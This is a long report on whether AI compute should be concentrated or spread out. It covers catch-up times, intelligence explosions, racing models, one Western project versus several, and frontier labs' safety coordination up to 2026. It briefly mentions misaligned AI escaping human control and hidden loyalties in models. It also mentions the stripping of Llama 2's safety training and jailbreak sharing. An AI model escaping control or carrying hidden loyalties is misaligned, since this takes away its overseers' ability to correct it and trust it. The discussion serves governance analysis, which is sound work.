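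With three rivals, the leader tips the balance if it joins second or third of the four, so its power is 1/2. With small owners, it tips the balance if they have already brought between 10 and 50 of their 60 units, so its power is 2/3. The same 40 units give it more power against a disorganised opposition, which shows why a share of compute can be a poor guide to power. However, control of AI isn't decided by a vote that 50% of the chips would win, and Leonardos and colleagues warn that these values ignore ethical commitments and practical constraints.

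Small owners gain influence when the leader has a strong rival. If two large owners hold 40 units each and small owners together hold 20, the small owners have half the power, because each large owner needs their support. But small owners may not stay small, since Leonardos and colleagues found that they can often increase the value of their resources by merging. Bitcoin's design assumes many independent participants, but owners can combine their machines in pools, and in March 2019 four pools produced more than half of its new blocks.

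Scrutiny works differently, because a single owner of compute can be enough to expose a fault. A leader could more easily pay three rivals to stay quiet than 6,000 strangers.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

A follower's distance from the leader can also be expressed in time:

catch-up time in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor is the follower's own. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it needs about 1.7 years to close a tenfold gap to the leader's present level. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold and the wait falls to about 0.9 years. These rates are illustrative, though OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on the falling cost of running open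 models.

| Follower's compute | Gap to a leader with 40 units | Time at 4× a year | Time at 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 2-fold | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 units | 10-fold | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.01 units | 4,000-fold | 6.0 years | 3.3 years |

How widely compute must be spread depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, suggests that the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, and with its compute still growing fourfold a year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current level in about five months.

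By then the leader will have more compute too. If both sides grow at the same rate, the follower stays 1.7 years behind. To catch up, it must grow faster, and the growth factor in the formula becomes the ratio of the two growth rates. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their compute grew at those rates, Anthropic would catch up in about 17 months. Closing a tenfold gap at the same rates would take eight years.

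The formula also assumes that a follower can add compute smoothly, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The formula leaves out talent, data, secret methods and the possibility that the leader has already bought the chips the follower needs.

Some followers do better than the formula predicts. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average, which at 12-fold annual growth would imply a 2.3-fold gap in compute. But all Chinese companies together owned only about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million, so a single Chinese developer was probably further behind in compute than the quality of its models would lead one to expect. Distillation and rented chips may account for some of the difference.

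### How a lead of months could become decisive

A follower three months behind can still compete for customers and check the leader's claims. That gap could matter much more with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen after one project becomes the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The project would decide whose orders the AGI follows, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the AGI quickly led to far more capable systems, the project might automate most of the economy, build an army or sabotage competing projects before anyone could stop it. It would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

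Suppose the leader automates its research three months before its nearest rival and then progresses ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still three months behind on the calendar, but the difference in capability is ten times as large as before.

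Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether such a speed-up is plausible in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Better AI systems would amount to a larger research workforce, but each further improvement would be harder to find. Historical estimates from three fields of AI research suggest that, once AI did all the work, the growth in workforce would outweigh the growing difficulty. If nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* offers guesses about what would follow full automation: about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

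### Reasons for doubt

In September 2026, AI was not yet improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That would require each one-point rise in models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper roughly estimates the actual gain at 9%, but reports signs that it is rising.

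Research also needs compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance a compute shortage would matter only in the late stages, which might be too late for the leader's rivals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that even then, there would be limits to how much AI could speed up physical work such as making chips.

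Rivals might also copy the leader. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) says that when OpenAI announced o1, it made similar systems easier to build just by publishing a graph showing that the model did better with more time to think. But a commenter on the paper objects that spies and leaks work at human speed, so if the leader's research became 100 times as fast, its secrets would not reach competitors 100 times as fast.

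In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies after one gained a temporary lead in AI. In about a fifth of the simulations the follower tended to catch up, whether the lead lasted three months or 24. A longer lead mainly made the bad outcomes worse. The leader reached at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39–46% of simulations with a three-month lead, and in 58–62% with a 24-month lead. These percentages depend on Sytsma's very wide range of assumptions, so they are not forecasts.

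Sytsma's results suggest that distributing compute after one actor has pulled ahead could come too late. In the model, the follower could respond once the leader had five times its income, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips. Without self-improving AI, the strongest response prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached it. With self-improving AI, it did so in only 12%. The model leaves out alliances and political reactions, which might help the follower.

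### When rivals deter, collude or race

Countries have long tried to keep a balance of power by joining forces against whichever of them threatened to dominate. The three rivals in the example hold 60 units between them, but that helps only if they cooperate. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought uses an equation in which bigger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

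Here Y₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* sets the speed of growth. If the units are economic output and *k* is set to 0.0025, the leader doubles from 40 to 80 in five years. Three rivals that do not trade with each other grow from 60 to 80 in total, losing their advantage over the leader. The 6,000 small owners, each growing alone, still have about 60 in total. If the rivals trade as a single economy, they reach 240. The equation leaves out technology sharing, which would help the smaller economies in every case.

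Deterrence requires rivals to notice what the leader is doing and to be able to hurt it. A country with a few well-hidden nuclear missiles can deter one with thousands, because even one explosion would be a disaster. The second-best AI system may not deter the best one, which might disable it first. Forethought suggests that countries could instead threaten war or withhold parts needed for making chips unless the leader shared its model. It considers a private company the least likely to take over the world, because the company's own government could seize it.

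Such threats could themselves cause a war. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might attack early if they expected a modest lead to become decisive. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the danger of miscalculation comes largely from the long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI.

Collusion is easier among a few large holders. The leader in the example would control 60 units if just one of its three rivals joined it. It would need 1,000 small owners to join it to control even half of the total. The five American frontier developers are close enough in compute to restrain each other, since the smallest had about a third as much as the largest at the end of 2025. If its compute grew fourfold a year, the smallest would reach the largest one's end-of-2025 level in nine months. But some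 of the five depend on each other for chips or money, and all are subject to the same government.

Near-equal rivals also have the most reason to race, because spending a little less time on safety could put one of them ahead. Miles Brundage argues in the Perry World House collection that fast AGI development is already leading companies to cut corners. A small owner that is years behind has little reason to join such a race because it has no chance of winning.

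### Does defence need as much compute as attack?

A defender's model often has to be nearly as good as the attacker's, but the defender may need to run far fewer copies. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws and the best model can find 90 of them. If the hospital uses that model first and fixes all 90, an attacker with the same model will find few new ones, even with 1,000 times as many chips. But if the attacker's model can find those 90 and five more, the hospital remains exposed to those five however many copies of its own model it runs.

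How quickly defenders deliver fixes can matter more than how much compute they have. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Extra compute for finding flaws would not have helped Firefox's developers, who had already fixed these flaws and needed to deliver the updates sooner.

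Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up attack and defence at similar rates in mostly digital fields such as computer security. In slower fields such as vaccination, a defender could have as much compute as the attacker and still respond too late.

### What each kind of holder could restrain

A university with 1,000 H100e could test an open-weight model for hidden behaviour, or show that a company's published safety method does not work. Such research could restrain a developer that makes false claims, as long as researchers have access to the model. It would not stop the developer from raising prices or using a secret model to gain power. OpenAI had about 1,700 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Even if the university's compute grew fourfold each year, it would take more than five years to reach that level.

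A national cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips would be about a fifteenth the size of the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. It could run an open-weight model for hospitals and ministries if a foreign provider cut them off, which would make the threat of a cut-off less effective. It would probably not match the frontier, since even with fourfold annual growth it would need two years to reach OpenAI's late-2025 level. It would also give the national government more power over its own citizens, who would need courts, a free press or their own compute to restrain it.

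A second or third frontier developer could take customers from a leader that overcharged them or quietly gave them worse answers. It could also make a coup harder by ensuring that no single group had exclusive access to the best systems. To do that, it would need models nearly as capable as the leader's secret ones, not just its public ones, and chips that could not be switched off by the leader or by a data center owner they both rent from. Two developers in the same country would do little to restrain a government that could take control of both. A developer in another country would be harder for that government to control, but more likely to become part of a race between states.

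## Why might fewer compute-rich actors be safer?

Opponents of spreading compute can accept that a few owners might abuse their power and still think many owners would be more dangerous. They make four arguments. Governments can oversee AI through its chips more easily if few organisations have large numbers of them. Developers with fewer rivals feel less pressure to cut safety work. A catastrophe is less likely if fewer organisations are able to cause one. And a small group can agree to slow down more easily than a large one. The first argument is mostly about engineering and inspection, while the others rely on simple mathematical models.

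### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

To regulate a technology, a government has to find it, measure it and keep it from people who break the rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is easier with compute than with data, algorithms or talent. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. In 2023, the world had only about 140 data centres in the size class used to train GPT-4. Chips are also easy to count and their speed is easy to measure, but nobody has a good way to measure a research team's talent.

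Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Ideas are much harder to withhold. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Finally, advanced chips come from very few suppliers, and one of them, TSMC, relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These properties could help governments keep a register of chips, for example, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be wise.

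These arguments only partly support having few owners. If 5,000 universities bought their own chips, the chips would still come from TSMC, and a register could still record every sale. Checking how the universities used them would be much harder. A team inspecting 100 sites a year could visit 20 sites at each of five companies, but would need 50 years to visit every university once.

The tools for checking are also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in a cooperative data centre, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to hide the training. Meters built into the chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work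 had started in April 2026, they might be widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, and governments may have lost their chance to require the meters.

Governing compute could also do harm, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets. A hacker could take over a remote off switch, and a government could use its control of compute to suppress dissent. Large companies might persuade the regulator to serve their interests. These controls would also miss some dangers that require little compute. For example, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

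Sastry and colleagues want governments to exempt small-scale compute from controls, protect privacy and review the controls regularly. Under such rules, thousands of people could own modest clusters without special oversight. The argument from governability is mainly against having many very large owners.

### How rivals can make each other less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could lead developers to take risks that none of them would take alone. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams'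 precautions.

In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and its victory is now more dangerous. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

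*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1, including two cases in which teams know more.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
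|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

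Hostility between teams also matters, not just their number. In the table, halving the hostility among five ignorant teams would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, while removing two of the teams would cut it only to 33%.

### What the racing result depends on

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, and one victory ends the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race between two states in which luck also affects the outcome. They find that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead is enough to win it. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI competition has no finish line. Rivals copy each other's advances, so one developer's progress can speed up the others. If that is right, a developer has less to gain by cutting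 safety to be first, however many rivals it has.

On the other hand, the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter may make the race look safer than it is, because developers that come second can also cause accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes.

*Racing to the Precipice* also does not address dividing a fixed amount of compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer by dividing a fixed pool of resources among firms. With more firms, the industry puts more of the pool into speed and less into safety, and disaster becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hurt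 a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Their results don't always favour having fewer developers or giving them less compute. When there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. A cautious public project could also improve safety, even though it would add a competitor. That supports the kind of public compute Konwinski wants, provided its managers put safety first.

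*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the danger with illustrative numbers. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its own compute to use for making AI more capable. Gan chose the inputs so that three competing labs would use half of their compute this way, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. That probability comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is much higher than many researchers would accept.

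| Labs and rules | Compute used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, removing one of the three labs reduces the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three reduces it by 69 points. If just one lab follows the rule, the risk falls only to 57%. So in this model, having fewer labs would help most if it made a common rule possible, but Gan doesn't examine whether it would.

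The model also partly supports open-source advocates. If every lab published each discovery immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow down as much as under the common rule. Actual open-source releases come later and leave out some research, so they would not have the full effect. They also reach foreign developers, whom the model does not include.

Even two developers may fail to restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. If disaster seems unlikely, both race. If it seems likely enough, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simpler game, where two players each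 choose once whether to develop safely. Both choose unsafe development if its risk of losing everything is below about 52%, and both choose safe development if that risk is above about 92%.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes it harder for firms to hold back, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival has time to react. The result differs in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams are safest when they know nothing, because those teams choose their safety level only once and can't respond to each other. Real developers can respond, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so inspections of their compute would probably make restraint easier.

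### When one mistake is enough

Developers might be dangerous in large numbers even if none of them cared about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some get it wrong. If the step is harmful, one overoptimistic person may be enough to make it happen. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but a single landowner, Thomas Austin, started a plague of them.

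If each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of making the mistake, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one makes it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 2%, the chance is 7.8% with four actors and 55% with 40. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers. Even developers that try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone.

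Actors who know about the problem can correct for it. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that estimates of a step's value follow a bell curve around the true value. A lone actor should then take the step if its estimate is above zero, but if four actors could take it, each should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. The actors could also compare their evidence before deciding, which is easier for four companies than for 40 that may not know about one another.

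The 55% figure assumes that each of the 40 owners is as likely to cause a disaster as each of the four. If 40 owners shared the same compute and each had only a 0.2% chance, the total risk would be 7.7%, almost the same as with four. Smaller owners might well be safer if the danger came from training the most advanced models, but they would be no safer if it came from a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, since running one copy takes few chips.

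People who act alone are sometimes right, as when an engineer reveals that a company has hidden a dangerous fault. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and his co-authors, points out that they conceded that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. The curse is most worrying when the action can't be undone, such as releasing a pathogen.

Similar arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If each developer has a 90% chance of joining a slowdown, the chance that all of them join is 66% with four developers and 1.5% with 40. Developers would also find it harder to monitor each other in the larger group, since four developers form six pairs and 40 form 780. But a small group still has to want an agreement, and only the leading developers' record can show whether they have wanted one.

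### When one check is enough

The same calculation can support having more actors. Suppose one of n actors tries to abuse its power, and each of the others has a 70% chance of failing to stop it. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7ⁿ⁻¹. The table compares this with the unilateralist's curse.

| Actors | Chance that at least one makes a disastrous mistake | Chance that nobody stops an abuser |
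|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 70% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 34% |
| 10 | 18% | 4.0% |
| 40 | 55% | less than 0.001% |

The two columns can't be added directly because the second applies only if someone attempts an abuse. If there were a 10% chance of that and the two disasters were equally bad, the total risk would be about 12% with one actor, 11% with two to four, and 19% with ten. Three actors would minimize the risk. If the chance of attempted abuse were 50%, the best number would be seven or eight. These inputs are all guesses, but they illustrate how people who agree on the formulas can disagree about how many actors there should be, depending on whether they mainly fear accidents or tyranny.

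A few strong rivals can also be more likely to stop an abuser than many small ones. In a group of 40 owners, if the 39 others were small and each had a 98% chance of failing to stop the abuser, there would be a 45% chance that they all failed. With three strong rivals, each with a 70% chance of failing, that chance would fall to 34%.

Both calculations also assume that the actors are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all behave alike, so that either all or none make the mistake, and either all or none fail to stop the abuser. With 40 actors, the chance of a disastrous mistake would fall from 55% to 29%, but the chance that nobody stops an abuser would rise from almost nothing to 35%. Adding another thousand actors would barely lower the 35%.

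Frontier developers are far from independent, since the five American ones answer to the same government and some rent chips from each other. Developers that distil the same stronger model may also copy its flaws. Similar technology can increase the pressure to race, too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely related. Ten owners in different countries, with different models and suppliers, might therefore restrain an abuser better than 100 that all depend on one cloud company.

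### One Western project or several?

Some proposals would reduce the number of leading Western AI developers to one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if the US government merged these developers or shut down all but the leader.

Merging Western AI companies into a single project would probably reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to expose faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

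Combining all American compute in one project might give the United States a larger lead over China, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. American politicians might also find it hard to justify a pause if they had created the project to beat China.

Power would become more concentrated. No Western competitor would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in the project's models, and the project would have less commercial reason to sell its best models. It would also work very closely with the president's administration. A law could require the project to share its models and accept outside oversight, but Hadshar and Davidson have not found a convincing way to enforce that law once the project became extremely powerful.

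A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it would also attract more determined attackers. If thieves had an independent 5% chance of stealing the best model from each of five companies, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. The single project would be safer unless the extra attacks raised its own risk above that. However, it might be so large that it had more employees and buildings to protect than the five companies combined.

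Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of merging the projects is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They compare one project with several, so their conclusion does not support giving thousands of organisations enough compute to train leading models.

The most serious argument for having fewer actors is that it could reduce the chance of AI systems escaping human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose that merging all projects into one would cut this risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Merging would then be worse overall if the original risk was 8%, since it would remove only 1.6 points, but worthwhile if the risk was 50%, since it would remove ten. Forethought acknowledged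 that this comparison could change its verdict, but had not modelled it.

Another reply is that security depends on the weakest company, because a spy who wants a near-frontier model can choose whichever of the five is easiest to steal from. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could protect several companies well enough, but say they are not experts on security.

China might also be unable to speed up much, in which case merging would be more likely to reduce racing. The evidence for this is mixed. China has far less compute, and Moonshot would be much slower without overseas chips, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best public American models. If the Chinese government felt threatened, it could also give its developers far more money and electricity than they have now.

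### What if one of the few is the bad actor?

The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh treat catastrophe as an accident. None of them includes a developer that wins the race safely and then uses its AI to seize power. Reducing the number of developers can therefore look better in these models than it would be in reality, because they include the accidents it prevents but not the abuses of power it makes easier.

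With a single controller, safety would depend on who that was. A controller with good intentions might be replaced after an election, a boardroom dispute or a coup. Its successor would inherit the most capable models and most of the compute, along with any power to switch off other people's chips. Dividing control among four companies would offer more protection, but only if at least one was able and willing to resist.

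The same concentration could also help a thief. If several organisations had equally good models and someone stole one, the others could use theirs to find the thief or repair the software under attack. If there were only one such model, its owner might be the only organisation able to defend against the thief. An insider who could secretly change that model might affect every hospital, ministry and army that used it.

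A few large companies may also be harder to regulate than their small number suggests. Suppose a weaker safety rule would save the industry $1 billion. If five companies shared the saving equally, each could spend nearly $200 million on lobbying and still profit. If 5,000 companies shared it, each would gain only $200,000 and might leave the lobbying to others. The regulator might also need the five companies' engineers to explain their systems, and its own staff might hope to work for those companies later. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics of slowing AI down have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

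A small group of companies can easily agree to limit dangerous research, but they could use the same meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Gan suggests that competition law should treat agreements on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, though the two may be hard to separate in practice. If five companies agreed that nobody should train a model above a certain size without a two-year safety review, they might prevent a disaster, but they would also stop any newcomer from overtaking them for two years.

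## How well did leading developers coordinate on safety from 2023 to mid-2026?

From early 2023 to August 2026, a handful of companies, nearly all of them American, built the most capable AI models. If a small group can easily agree to hold back, these companies should have been able to do so in that time. They signed promises, wrote joint guidance and told one another about attacks on their models, but never publicly agreed to delay or limit a model together.

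| Arrangement | Who took part | Who stayed outside |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta | xAI, the French developer Mistral and all Chinese developers |
| Frontier Model Forum, from July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments, from May 2024 | 20 companies, including xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot |
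| The Forum's information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's six members | xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers |
| Cross-testing of models, August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone else, including Google |
| Sharing of data on distillation, April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | xAI and all Chinese developers |

### Statements and promises

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under its proposal, outsiders could verify the pause, all key actors would take part, and governments would impose a pause if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched xAI less than four months later. No leading developer paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI,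 Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to no specific action.

The White House obtained more specific promises on 21 July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept the commitments.

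Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, though a company could score badly there by keeping its security arrangements private. Companies could also earn points for things they would have done anyway, such as reporting what their models could do, which all 16 did and which also advertises the models.

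### Shared standards

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit for AI safety. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications*. They offer guidance on topics such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, deciding how much capability is too dangerous, and reporting incidents. The Forum has also helped allocate more than $10 million for safety research, according to its *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*. Anthropic alone spent about that much on compute every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

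Members of the Frontier Model Forum kept their White House promises better than other companies did. Wang and colleagues found that the six members met 74% of the indicators on average, against 41% for the other ten companies. But the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says it admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models and already have a record of safety work, so its members might have scored just as well without it.

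At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of sixteen companies, later joined by four more, made a stronger promise. They agreed to publish frameworks setting out the limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The first sixteen had until February 2025 to publish. That month, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks companies' safety promises, reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short in some way.

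Twelve of the 20 signatories eventually published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research group that tests AI models, names six that did not: Mistral, Inflection, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung published documents that covered only part of what they had promised.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18%. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

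This was a demanding standard for a young industry, but the companies could have scored much higher by copying each other. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. The Forum's six members averaged 24% and the other six companies averaged 14%, so even the members had adopted only some of their peers' best ideas.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends outside checks, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission. Anthropic's check covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe.

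Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public documents and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven of the nine also appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer. Their average score barely rose, from 1.40 to 1.47 on a scale where a C is worth 2, and the Institute changed some of the indicators between the two editions.

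Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. It also objected to a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. That objection would apply equally to the Forum, where companies write the guidance they are expected to follow.

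### Shared information

At the end of 2024, only seven of the 16 signatories of the White House's voluntary AI commitments showed evidence of belonging to a body that exchanged information about risks, and for most of them that body was the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or steal them, and newly discovered abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

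A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged, among other things, collections of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The Forum gave no figures and named no model that had become safer as a result. The exchange is still plausibly useful, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Members also give up very little by sharing, since a company can warn a rival about a jailbreak without delaying anything of its own.

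OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at keeping secrets they had been told to protect, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

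OpenAI and Anthropic each switched off some safeguards on their models so that the other could test them properly, which took a degree of trust. But all the models tested were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's next release. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

### Was the distillation exchange about safety?

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to distil their models in breach of their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

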